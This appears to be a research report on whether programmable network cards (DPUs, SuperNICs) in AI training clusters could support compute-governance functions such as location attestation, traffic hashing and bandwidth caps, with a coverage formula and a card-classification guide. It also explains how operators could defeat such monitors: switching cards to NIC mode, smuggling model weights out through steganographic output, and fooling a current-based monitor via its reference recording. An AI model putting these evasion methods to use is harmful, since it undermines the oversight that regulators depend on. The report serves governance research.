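# DPUs and SuperNICs in AI training clusters, and how much frontier compute a governance regime built on them could reach

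## Network cards in an AI training cluster

Every server needs a network card, or NIC (network interface card), to exchange data with other machines. A plain NIC moves data but runs no general-purpose software of its own. A data processing unit (DPU) is a NIC with its own general-purpose processor, memory and operating system, all separate from the server's main processor. Cloud companies adopted DPUs to take networking, storage and security work off their servers' main processors, and some of the servers that train large AI models now carry them as well. DPUs interest researchers who study how governments or treaty partners might oversee AI development, because a small computer at the network port, outside the reach of the server's user, could in principle log, limit or certify what the server does.

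Whether it could do so in practice depends a good deal on where the card sits in the server. A training server typically has several network cards on two separate networks, and some of the heaviest training traffic passes through none of them.

### One training step

Training a frontier model takes far more accelerators (chips that do the AI computation, usually GPUs) than one server can hold. Meta (2025) reported that its clusters grew from about 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then 129,000 in less than two years. Meta (2026) describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several data centres and regions.

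*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's server for Nvidia's H100 GPU. One tray holds eight GPUs, each linked to the other seven through Nvidia's NVLink connections and a set of switch chips. These scale-up links connect accelerators directly within a server or, in newer designs, a rack, without using network cards. A second tray holds eight network cards, one per GPU, which connect to the back-end network (also called east-west or scale-out). This network links accelerators in different servers during training. The third tray holds two main processors and the cards for the front-end, or north-south, network, which links servers to storage, users and management systems. Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, counts one front-end card per main processor and 3,072 such servers in a cluster of 24,576 GPUs. That makes 24,576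 back-end cards and 6,144 front-end cards.

A training step begins when the server fetches a batch of text from storage over the front-end network. The GPUs run the batch through the model (the forward pass) and measure the error in its predictions. They then work backwards to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass, which produces the gradients) and update the parameters. Most of the communication during a step occurs because engineers divide the work among many GPUs, usually in several ways at once.

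*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works out the traffic for a model about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards. Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer across several GPUs, which must then add up their partial results and share the total, an operation called AllReduce. With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 768 numbers per token and two bytes per number, each AllReduce has a payload of about 50 MB, and in the paper's example eight GPUs perform one every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. In the common ring method, where each GPU passes chunks of data to a neighbour, each of *p* GPUs sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the payload, which is about 88 MB here. Each GPU would therefore have to send about 59 GB per second, more than the 50 GB per second that a 400 Gb/s network card can carry.

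Engineers therefore usually keep tensor-parallel traffic on scale-up links. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building verification hardware around AI chips, lists an H100's bandwidth as 900 GB per second over NVLink and 128 GB per second over PCIe, the server's general-purpose internal connection, through which data reaches the network cards.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different groups of GPUs. Each group sends its output to the next, again about 50 MB in the example. Because these transfers happen only at the boundaries between groups, they can travel between servers over the back-end network. Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different batches and then combines their gradients. For the small model, this means a 256 MB payload once per update, which can also travel over the back-end network. Gradients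 grow with the model, so at two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would produce 2 TB of them. The servers also periodically send logs and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state, to storage over the front-end network.

A device on the front-end network could record training data entering the cluster and checkpoints leaving it, but not gradients. A device on the back end would capture gradients and pipeline traffic between servers, but not exchanges that stay on scale-up links. Avesani and colleagues add that scale-up links are hard to inspect without specialised hardware, whereas standard tools can often capture packets on an Ethernet back end. Capturing those packets at full speed is harder. Meta's training traffic, for example, arrives in millisecond bursts that can fill a card's entire bandwidth.

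### What a plain NIC does

Conventional network traffic passes through the operating system, which uses the main processor to copy the data between areas of memory. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this becomes a bottleneck. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) removes the bottleneck by letting network cards move data directly between the memories of two machines, without the main processor handling it. An extension called GPUDirect lets the card read and write GPU memory in the same way.

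Some clusters run RDMA on InfiniBand, a dedicated type of network, while others run it on Ethernet using a protocol called RoCE. Meta chose RoCE. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), IBM also chose RoCE, and it adopted RDMA together with GPUDirect because they make training faster than conventional networking does.

A plain NIC wraps and unwraps RDMA packets in hardware at full speed, but it cannot run general-purpose software, and it is controlled by the host (the server the card is plugged into). In the system that Meta (2024) describes, a program on the host's main processor waits for the receiving machine to signal that it is ready and then instructs the card to send. The data path, which carries the traffic itself, bypasses the main processor, but the control path, which software uses to configure and monitor the card, still runs through it.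 Whoever controls the host's operating system would therefore normally control a plain NIC too.

### What a DPU adds

Mellanox, a network company that Nvidia later bought, made the first BlueField, the card that began Nvidia's DPU line. It joined a chip with Arm processor cores to an existing plain NIC with a PCIe switch on one card, according to Patrick Kennedy of the hardware publication ServeTheHome. An industry analyst interviewed by Judge in *The DPU dilemma* calls such cards "a server within a server". *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) lists BlueField-2, the second generation, with only 16 GB of main memory and notes that DPU cores are generally weaker than the host's.

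Because a DPU has its own operating system, it can run a firewall, a storage service or a monitoring program even if the host's software is hostile or broken. A separate management port lets the operator reach the card without going through the host. Two security features affect whether an outsider could believe what the card reports. Secure boot makes a device refuse any firmware (the low-level code that runs it) that lacks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. An attacker with physical access can sometimes get unsigned code accepted by disturbing the chip's voltage during the check. Attestation is a statement, signed by the device, that identifies the device and the firmware and software it is running. Plain NICs can have both features too, but on a DPU they can also cover software the operator has installed.

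Product names don't reliably show whether a network card is a DPU. Intel calls its DPUs infrastructure processing units (IPUs). SuperNIC is Nvidia's marketing name for cards built for traffic between GPUs, only some of which contain a DPU-class processor. Some cloud companies build their own offload cards, which take over networking, storage and management from the server's main processor. Amazon's Nitro is the best-known.

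According to the *Survey on Heterogeneous Computing*, the processor cores in most DPUs sit beside the main flow of packets. Forwarding rules on the card send some packets to the cores and pass the rest directly to the host. A DPU may therefore carry all of a server's traffic while its cores examine almost none of it. Sending more packets through the cores adds delay.

### Why clouds bought DPUs, and why training networks often did without

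Large cloud companies found that about 30% of their processor cores were busy with infrastructure work such as networking, security and storage. With 70% left for customers, a company needs about 1.4 times as many servers to do the same paid work. Moving the infrastructure work to a cheaper, more efficient processor on the network card lets the company sell those cores to customers.

The second reason was isolation, since a cloud company rents machines to strangers and has to keep each tenant away from the others and from its own management systems. Software on the host can do this as long as the company controls the host's lowest layer. That control is lost in bare-metal rental, where the tenant gets the whole machine, including the operating system. Bare metal is popular for AI work because it gives full access to the GPUs. A DPU lets the provider run its isolation software on the network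 card, where the tenant cannot alter it. According to Nvidia, cloud providers already manage front-end traffic this way, running their control software on the card's Arm cores.

Both reasons for using a DPU are weaker on the back end. RDMA already moves data without involving the main processor, so there is less work to offload. A company that trains its own models in its own cluster may have no outside tenants to guard against. Nvidia presents the DPU as the card for the front end and the SuperNIC as the card for GPU traffic, although in its newest systems the DPU can also configure the back-end cards.

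The analyst in Judge's article, which dates from the early days of the market, put programmable cards at three to five times the price of a standard NIC. In a server like Meta's, upgrading all eight back-end cards would cost four times as much as upgrading the two front-end cards, if the premium per card were the same. Programmable cards can also increase power use, and the *Survey on Heterogeneous Computing* cites an estimate of 6 to 13% more for one application. That figure does not apply directly to a GPU server, whose accelerators use far more electricity than its network cards, but the extra heat still needs cooling. Latency matters too, because the GPUs in a training job wait for one another and a delay at one card can hold up the rest.

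Nvidia rates its BlueField-3 DPU at 400 Gb/s, the same as the back-end cards in Meta's H100 servers, so raw speed is not an obstacle. But operators have reason to be wary of adding software to their network cards. When Meta moved to 400 Gb/s, it found that a firmware change had introduced bugs into the cards' congestion control and made the problem harder to diagnose. It then trained for more than a year with congestion control turned off on the cards.

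### Why governance researchers took an interest

Frontier training currently needs thousands of accelerators with fast connections between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes from this that an auditor who cannot establish which devices belonged to a cluster cannot tell whether a developer has reported all of its training. Network cards are a natural place to look for this information because traffic between servers has to pass through them.

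Modifying network cards could also be faster than waiting for new accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that accelerators with built-in verification features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Reprogramming or replacing an existing part could take two to four years if integration went smoothly. The report considers the network card the most promising part for third parties to modify, and cites Nitro as a precedent for using one as a security boundary. The card would have to be redesigned or reprogrammed for the job, so an installed DPU is at best a starting point. The report also expects that this would require substantial cooperation from data-centre operators, because the largest have their own network hardware and would find it costly to replace.

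Other proposals would monitor the network links instead of relying on the network cards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list separate network taps, which intercept data between chips, as one of six possible layers of verification. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway at the front-end boundary of the data centre that needs no processor trusted by both sides, because proving to two rivals that a chip is free of hidden flaws is very hard. The same difficulty applies to a regime that relies on DPUs, since both sides would have to trust them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues concede that monitoring the front end does not directly prevent a secret computation, though it makes the results hard to smuggle out. Taps on the back end could capture the computation's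 own data, but Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects that the speeds there would force a monitor to sample traffic at random instead of recording all of it.

Whether a DPU sits outside the inspected party's control also depends on who that party is. The commercial product protects a cloud company from its tenants, so a regulator could use it to inspect a tenant if the cloud company is willing to help. But a cloud company or AI developer under inspection owns the card, holds the management credentials and chooses the software, so the card is under its control.

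A governance regime could therefore reach only the frontier compute in servers with a card that can run the necessary software, handles the necessary traffic, and is controlled by someone willing to use it for that purpose. A count of installed DPUs helps establish only the first condition, and only partly. For example, if the two front-end cards in each of Meta's 3,072 servers were DPUs, all 24,576 GPUs would be in servers with a DPU, but the gradients would still leave through the other eight cards in each server.

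## Deciding what the card must do before counting it

Whether such a cluster counts as covered depends on what the cards must do. Its front-end DPUs could confirm that the servers exist, but could not limit the back-end traffic between them. Coverage here means the share of AI compute on which DPUs could perform a stated governance function. It differs by function, so nobody can check an estimate that doesn't name one.

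This section distinguishes five functions, drawn from proposals for verifying AI agreements that were not written specifically for DPUs. Baker and colleagues suggest tapping network cards, InfiniBand connections or switches. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call for special switching equipment, and Cankaya and colleagues describe a purpose-built gateway. None of them specifies a DPU. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight proposals into categories such as off-chip verification, bandwidth restrictions and offline licensing, and they have no category for DPUs either. The nearest match is the suggestion in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* to modify the network card. A proposal built on DPUs may exist elsewhere, but the claims about DPUs below are mostly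 inferred from designs for other devices.

### Confirming that a server exists, and where

This is the least demanding function. The card needs a private key that nobody can copy and a route by which a verifier can send it a fresh random number to sign. Either the front-end network or the management port can provide that route. The card does not need to see any training traffic.

Scher and Thiergart describe how an AI chip, or a second processor added beside it, could also give evidence of its location by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds cannot have come from more than 200 km away. A late reply proves very little, since the device may be nearby but slow. The weak point is the device's key, because anyone who extracts it can answer from anywhere.

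A plain NIC with attestation could do this about as well as a DPU, so a count of DPUs understates how many servers could be verified through their network cards. But the card proves only its own location. An owner could move a server's eight GPUs elsewhere and leave the card behind, still responding. The verifier would also need evidence that the GPUs are still with the card, such as a signed attestation from the GPUs or a count by an inspector. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspections could begin immediately if countries granted access.

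Cards also cannot reveal a server that nobody has declared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. An estimate of worldwide coverage must include these chips in the total, even if no card reports them.

### Refusing to start an unlicensed server

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. Baker and colleagues outline a version in which chips slow themselves down unless they periodically receive a signed confirmation from the verifier. They also suggest a softer variant in which a few of the inspected party's own chips would grant the licences while the verifier watched all communication with those chips. The verifier would know of every licence but could not veto any.

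A lock on a DPU, unlike one on the accelerator itself, would have to control something that the server needs in order to start, such as its boot disk or its power. If the owner can install a local disk, or start the machine with the card removed, the lock fails and the GPUs work as well as before. Cutting off the front-end network would be even weaker, because a cluster that was already running could keep training over its back-end cards with data stored on its own disks.

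An inventory of cards would not show any of this, because two servers with the same DPU may start in different ways, and only one may depend on the card. For locks outside the AI chip, Baker and colleagues propose a tamper-proof enclosure around the whole server. A DPU could perhaps serve as the lock inside such an enclosure, but much of the security would come from the enclosure.

### Committing to everything that enters and leaves

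A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. In practice nobody can find different data with the same hash, and the hash does not reveal the data. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway at the boundary of the data centre that hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions and passes only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the declared computation.

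Random checks work well here. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is.

To do the gateway's job, DPUs would have to process the contents of every packet that crosses the boundary, not just log connections. They would also have to rewrite packet headers and even out packet timing, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in either. This would be a heavy load for cards whose cores normally examine almost none of the traffic. Still, Cankaya and colleagues expect that operators would spread some of the gateway's work over many smaller units, perhaps one for each pod (a group of closely connected accelerators), so spreading it over the servers' front-end cards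 is not far-fetched.

Partial deployment is of very little use for this function. If 99 of every 100 servers have a suitable DPU, the remaining one can collect results from the others over the back-end network and send them out unrecorded. Counting server by server would therefore give 99% coverage for a cluster whose real coverage is close to zero.

Even a complete perimeter would not stop a hidden training run inside it, and the results might still leak. The operator of a language model can hide information in the small random variations of the model's output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would survive replay checks. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to about 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is their worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls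 every output. Making the computation exactly reproducible would shrink the leak, and they cite recent work suggesting that this is feasible with little loss of speed.

### Recognising training from traffic between accelerators

For this function the card must sit on the back end, which carries gradients and pipeline traffic. Baker and colleagues compare taps at different distances from the chip. A tap on the chip's memory or NVLink connections would capture the most, but it would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. A tap at the network card or switch would capture less, but the rate there falls to around 100 GB per second and the specifications are more open. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a tap might mainly support re-execution, in which the verifier reruns random parts of a declared job on trusted machines,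 and would be less convincing as a guarantee on its own.

Among the more distant positions, the network card has one advantage over the switch. A server joins the back-end network at its card, so a tap there would miss only traffic that stays on the scale-up links. Cankaya notes that back-end traffic can turn back at a low-level switch and never reach a tap above it, whereas front-end traffic passes through every level of its network on the way in or out.

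It is less clear what the card would do with the traffic. At 100 GB per second, a tap fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to take samples or analyse the data as it passes. If the accelerators encrypt what they exchange, someone has to supply the keys. The last step is to confirm from the captured data that the cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

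A less ambitious version would look only at patterns, such as the volume and timing of traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using power, bandwidth and processor-activity data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That accuracy applies to cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises training as something else. A plain NIC or a switch can also count bytes, so this version may not need a DPU.

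Detecting hidden training may not require access to the network. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that measured only the electric current a GPU drew. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference (running a finished model), with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, it relies on a reference recording of the declared work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

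### Capping bandwidth between groups of accelerators

Scher and Thiergart would let the accelerators in a pod communicate at full speed but severely restrict the pod's connection to the outside. Separate pods could not usefully train together, because the gradients they would need to exchange are enormous. The pods could still run finished models for users, since text is small enough to send over the restricted connection.

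Their example uses pods of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to about 810 GB. A pod has to send and receive that amount for every batch, or once every 6.2 seconds, which requires about 131 GB per second in each direction. For inference, they assume the pod handles 40,000 tokens per second at 17 bits per token, which requires 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less.

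The gap is smaller for training methods designed for slow connections. Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold cut in the data exchanged at each synchronisation and another hundredfold cut in how often pods synchronise. This brings the training requirement down to 13.1 MB per second. A limit of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB per second, would then slow training by a factor of about 100 and still leave enough bandwidth for the tokens. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so they would permit full speed at intervals, for example once every 48 hours. Their numbers are illustrative and assume data parallelism alone, and better methods of distributed training would require a tighter limit.

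In their design, the networking equipment has a physical switch, so an inspector or a camera can see which setting is in force. A DPU would apply the limit in software, which a camera can't check, so the verifier would have to rely on attestation.

The limit would also have to apply to every link. A pod of 128 H100s in servers like Meta's has 128 back-end cards and 32 front-end cards, and a single unrestricted card can carry several hundred thousand times the permitted rate. The back-end cards would have to distinguish traffic within the pod, which must stay fast, from traffic leaving it. Switches at the edge of the pod seem a more natural place to do this. A regime that used the cards anyway might not need a DPU in every slot, since in Nvidia's BlueField Astra design one DPU controls all of a server's network traffic.

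### From functions to a coverage figure

In Meta's cluster, which has DPUs only on the front end, the number of GPUs that a governance regime could reach depends on which function the card must perform.

| Function | What the card must see or control | GPUs with a DPU in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm existence and location | Its own key and a route to the verifier | All 24,576 |
| Refuse to start | The boot disk, the power supply or something equally necessary | All or none, depending on how the servers start |
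| Hash everything in and out | Every packet that crosses the cluster's boundary | All, if no other link leads outside |
| Recognise training | Traffic between accelerators in different servers | None |
| Cap bandwidth between pods | Every link out of each pod | None, unless the DPUs control the back-end cards |

A card in the right place may still be switched to a mode in which its processor does nothing, or belong to someone who refuses to help. A full estimate has to allow for these possibilities too. One way to do so is to divide the compute into segments, such as one company's clusters of one server type, and add up what each segment contributes:

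coverage = Σ (*w* × *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*)

The sum runs over all segments, and the letters stand for the following:

- *w* is the segment's share of the total compute, in a common unit such as H100-equivalents, which express different accelerators as a number of H100s of the same computing power.
- *a* is the fraction of the segment's compute in servers that contain a DPU.
- *b* is the fraction of that compute for which the DPU is on the path that the function needs.
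- *c* is the fraction of what then remains for which the DPU's own processor is active and able to run the function.
- *d* is the fraction of what is still left for which whoever controls the DPU will cooperate, or a government can compel them to.

In a hypothetical fleet with 100 units of compute, servers with DPUs account for 60. The DPU is on the path the regime needs for half of that compute, or 30 units, and its processor is active and capable for 80% of those, or 24 units. Companies that control three quarters of the 24 will cooperate, so the regime reaches 18 units, or 18% of the fleet's compute. Counting only the DPUs would have given 60%.

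Each fraction is measured in compute rather than in cards or servers, because a thousand old servers with DPUs may hold less compute than a hundred new ones without them. Only *w* and *a* stay the same across functions. Even willingness to cooperate can depend on the function, since a cloud company might agree to confirm where its servers are but refuse to record its customers' traffic.

### Why separate percentages cannot be multiplied

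Every fraction after *a* applies only to the compute that met the earlier conditions. Evidence may not come in that form. An analyst might learn from one source that 60% of a fleet has DPUs, and from another that operators willing to cooperate run 70% of the fleet. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which is correct only if those operators run the same share of the compute with DPUs as of the compute without them.

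Without that assumption, the figures give only a range for the overlap. Since 60% and 70% add up to 130%, the two groups must overlap in at least 30% of the fleet. The overlap is at most 60%, the size of the smaller group.

The assumption is doubtful because the company that chooses the network cards often also decides whether to cooperate. Suppose a cloud company owns half of the fleet, has DPUs in all of its servers and cooperates fully. In the other half, 20% of the compute has DPUs and 40% belongs to cooperative operators. Across the whole fleet, 60% of the compute still has DPUs and 70% still belongs to cooperative operators, but the overlap is now between 50% and 60%. If instead the reluctant operators, who hold 30% of the fleet, have DPUs everywhere, only half of the DPU-equipped compute belongs to cooperative operators, and the overlap is 30%. The formula divides the fleet by operator,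 which replaces some of this guesswork with information.

The problem grows with the number of conditions. If four conditions are true of 60%, 70%, 80% and 75% of a fleet, the share that meets all four could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Multiplying the percentages would give about 25%, which is far more precise than the evidence supports.

### Who controls the card

The last fraction, *d*, needs the most care because Nvidia's claims about isolation are easy to misread as claims about oversight. Nvidia describes BlueField as keeping monitoring and policy enforcement separate from the host system, but that separation holds against a cloud's tenant, not against an owner who trains on its own cluster. Such an owner can change the DPU's software, stop the DPU's processor from handling traffic, or install another card beside it.

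Attestation would make some of this harder to hide. If a regulator knew which software each card should run, a signed statement from the card could reveal a change. The regulator would still need inspections to find extra or missing cards, and would have to trust the manufacturer's keys. All of this depends on someone compelling the owner to accept it. When a cluster's owner is also the party under inspection, *d* should therefore be zero unless the estimate cites a law or agreement that would make it higher. If a cloud company rents out some clusters and trains its own models on others, the two groups belong in separate segments.

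Domestic regulation with cooperative cloud providers is the easier case. Ansari cites a 2023 US executive order that required reports from cloud providers hosting very large clusters. The government revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari argues it showed that such reporting was administratively workable, even if nobody had tested its accuracy against deception.

But cooperation also weakens the case for DPUs. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, accelerator types and network use for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable for governance now. If a regulator trusts the cloud company, it may be able to answer many of its questions from them. A DPU would be more useful for restricting a tenant, or for producing evidence that billing systems don't collect.

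Agreements between rival states are much harder, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats them as a separate threat model from domestic oversight. The party under inspection may be a government that holds the hardware and can call on some of the world's best attackers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that researchers should give very low priority to building general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rivals could both trust. Researchers have demonstrated a hardware backdoor made by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Even an electron microscope would have great difficulty finding it, because it adds no circuitry and leaves the layout unchanged. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics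 and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

The draft proposes that each side use processors that it alone trusts, and that these check one another's results. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones without logic, such as a passive splitter that copies the light in a fibre. A commercial DPU, by contrast, runs a full operating system, and its manufacturer can sign new firmware for it. Baker and colleagues identify the designer's authority to sign updates as a problem whenever one side distrusts the designer. If a US–China agreement relied on Nvidia's cards, China could fear that they contained hidden functions, and the United States could fear that China had tampered with the cards it held.

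DPUs might still have some value between rivals. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to avoid detection, so several imperfect monitors could deter it if the chance of setting off at least one of them were high enough. Cankaya asks for a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Using DPUs that operators have already installed would make both targets easier to meet. But Cankaya warns that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica, and replicas are easy to obtain when the monitor is a commercial product.

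In the invented fleet, 24 units meet the technical conditions under any regime. A domestic regime would reach 18% of the fleet if cooperating cloud providers controlled 18 of those units. A treaty between rivals that accepted only evidence both sides could trust would get almost none from the DPUs alone, so it would need separate taps, power sensors or inspectors to verify what the 24 units were doing.

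## Telling a programmable card from a plain one

Two fractions in the coverage formula depend on the model of network card: *a*, the share of compute in servers that contain a DPU, and *c*, the share where the DPU's own processor is active and able to do the job. Purchase records and server specifications often list each card's part number, which can be used to find the manufacturer's datasheet. The reader can then classify the card by answering five questions in order.

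1. Does it have general-purpose processor cores and its own main memory? A DPU's datasheet gives a number of cores, usually Arm, and several gigabytes of memory. A few megabytes of flash only hold firmware. A card that fails here is not a DPU, and the other questions only show what it could contribute as a plain NIC.
2. Is the processor switched on when the card ships?
3. Can the operator, or a third party such as a regulator, load software onto it?
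4. Can it attest its firmware? The term to look for is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for attestation. Secure boot alone is not enough, because it gives an outsider no evidence of what the card is running.
5. Can software on the host turn the card back into a plain NIC?

The first answer determines *a*. The second, third and fifth affect *c*, and the fourth matters whenever the verifier does not trust the operator's word.

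### BlueField-3 as a DPU and as a SuperNIC

Nvidia's BlueField-3 is the hardest family to classify by name, because the company sells it as both a DPU and a SuperNIC. *Supported Platforms and Interoperability* lists 23 BlueField-3 part numbers. All ten DPUs have 16 Arm cores and 32 GB of memory, and all nine SuperNICs have 8 cores and 16 GB. The other four are storage controllers with 16 cores and 48 GB.

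Both BlueField-3 products pass the first test. Sixteen gigabytes is as much memory as Nvidia puts on most BlueField-2 cards, which it sells as DPUs. Nvidia's hardware guide, which covers both BlueField-3 products, says the cards ship with Ubuntu Linux and can run customers' own Linux applications. It also lists a 128 GB solid-state drive for the card's operating system, logs and applications. The drive has ample room for logs, but traffic arriving at 400 Gb/s would fill it in under three seconds.

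The part number distinguishes the two products more reliably than the model name. In Nvidia's list, the DPUs' numbers begin with 900-9D3B6, and the SuperNICs' with 900-9D3B4 or 900-9D3D4. ConnectX cards, which have no Arm cores, follow a different pattern, such as 900-9X81Q-00CN-ST0 for one ConnectX-8 model and 900-9X91E-00EB-ST0 for one ConnectX-9 model. The prefixes are a convenient shortcut, but looking up the whole number is safer.

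Model names are easy to confuse. The B3220 is a DPU and the B3220L is a SuperNIC, though both have two 200 Gb/s ports. If an inventory lists a B3220L as a B3220, it will show twice as many cores as the card has and the wrong shipped mode. An inspector with only a photograph of the card could look for a power cable, since Nvidia's guide requires an extra eight-pin supply for the DPU models but not for the SuperNICs.

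Features can differ between part numbers, even within one generation. Nvidia marks secure boot as enabled on some BlueField-2 models and does not mention it for others, so knowing that a card is a BlueField-2 is not enough to tell whether it will refuse unsigned firmware.

### DPU mode and NIC mode

A BlueField card can have suitable cores that are inactive. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* explains that BlueField DPUs ship in DPU mode, in which the Arm cores control the card's network functions, while BlueField-3 SuperNICs ship in NIC mode. In NIC mode, a BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive and the host sees an ordinary ConnectX adapter. Nvidia says this mode reduces power consumption, improves network performance and uses less of the host's memory.

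In DPU mode, the host has no network access until software on the Arm cores has loaded its forwarding rules. The first packet of a new flow (a series of packets between the same endpoints) can then go to the cores, which classify it and write a rule into the card's built-in switch. Later packets follow the rule and bypass the cores. Nvidia calls the route through the cores the slow path and the route around them the fast path. A monitoring program on the cores could therefore record that two servers had opened a connection, but almost none of the data they exchanged.

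By default, an administrator on the host can switch a BlueField-3 between NIC mode and DPU mode with a single command. The change takes effect only after both the Arm cores and the network hardware are reset, and Nvidia recommends a full power cycle. In a cluster with eight BlueField-3 SuperNICs per server, switching to DPU mode would require operators to interrupt every server and then maintain eight more small computers in each. Each host would also depend on its cards, because the host's network driver cannot load until the card's driver has finished configuring itself.

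The operator can block the host from changing the mode. A stricter version of DPU mode, which Nvidia calls Zero Trust, can also stop the host from installing firmware, reading the card's hardware counters or using its management interface. To switch a card from Zero Trust to NIC mode, someone must first return it to ordinary DPU mode and reset the system.

All these protections restrict only the host. The operator can still change the mode from the card's own operating system or through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor for remote administration. Nvidia lists no way to lock either route, so whoever holds the card's passwords can turn Zero Trust off and then select NIC mode. A verifier that expected regular signed reports from software on the card would at least notice when the reports stopped.

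Finding the current mode therefore requires checking the installed card, since the part number only gives the mode in which it shipped. The relevant setting, INTERNAL_CPU_OFFLOAD_ENGINE, is easy to misread because 0 means the engine is enabled and the card is in DPU mode, while 1 means NIC mode. Software that lists a server's hardware can also mislead. According to Broadcom, which owns the server software company VMware, VMware's ESXi system detects a BlueField in NIC mode as a regular NIC. A count from purchase records would include that card as a DPU, but a count from ESXi would not. The first count is closer to *a* and the second to *c*.

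### Programmable cards without an operating system

Many network cards are more programmable than a fixed-function card but less programmable than a DPU. Some have a programmable packet pipeline, a series of hardware stages that compare each packet's header with a table of rules and then forward, drop, count or alter the packet. The operator can change the rules, but the pipeline cannot run an arbitrary program. Others have small embedded cores that run short programs when a packet arrives or a transfer finishes.

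Nvidia's ConnectX cards belong in this middle group. Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC*, a 2025 datasheet, mentions no general-purpose cores. The only memory listed in Nvidia's manual for the card is a 64 MB flash chip and a much smaller chip for settings. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC* also lists no general-purpose cores, though it advertises a programmable RDMA transport and programmable congestion control.

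Someone reading quickly could wrongly answer yes to the first question for ConnectX-8, because the card contains a kind of processor core. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 Is A SuperNIC Designed For Blackwell Systems* describes the card's data path accelerator (DPA) as an event processor based on RISC-V, an open processor design. BlueField-3 has a DPA in addition to its Arm cores, and Nvidia (2021) also listed a programmable data-path accelerator for ConnectX-7.

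Nvidia's programming guide *DPA Development* states that the DPA "cannot be used as a standalone CPU". A program on the host, or on the Arm cores of a DPU, has to load the DPA code, allocate its memory and create the queues it uses. When that program ends, the system frees everything the program set up on the DPA. Each DPA thread gets less than 8 KB of stack, the working memory for its function calls.

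The DPA's limits matter more for governance than the small size of its cores. A ConnectX card has no DPU program to manage the DPA, so the host has to do it, and whoever controls the host can stop the code running on the DPA. That code can send and receive only on queues that its managing program created. A regulator's monitoring code therefore could not generally monitor the traffic that a training job sends through other queues.

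The DPA on a BlueField-3 runs unsigned code by default, but the owner can restrict it to signed programs. To do this, the owner sends a public key to Nvidia, which returns a signed configuration file that installs the key on the card. The owner then adds certificates for approved programs and switches on authentication. Since the owner can later transfer the key to someone else, a regulator could in principle hold it and decide which programs may run, but could not make the managing program run any of them.

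### The test applied to each family

The AMD, Broadcom and Intel entries in the table below are provisional. AMD markets its Pensando Pollara and Vulcano cards as NICs with a programmable packet pipeline for AI networks, and sells other Pensando cards as DPUs. Broadcom sells Thor 2 and Thor Ultra as NICs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calls BlueField-4, the successor to BlueField-3, "a completely different class of device" from Thor Ultra. The *Survey on Heterogeneous Computing* treats IPUs as DPUs under another name, which should cover both Intel's E2100 and its E2200.

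Product categories like these give a reasonable initial answer to the first question, but they reveal little about the mode a card ships in, attestation or who can load software. Where an answer is marked "to check", an analyst should take it from the manual for the exact model.

| Card | Own cores and memory | On as shipped | Operator can load software | Firmware attestation | Host can make it a plain NIC | Result |
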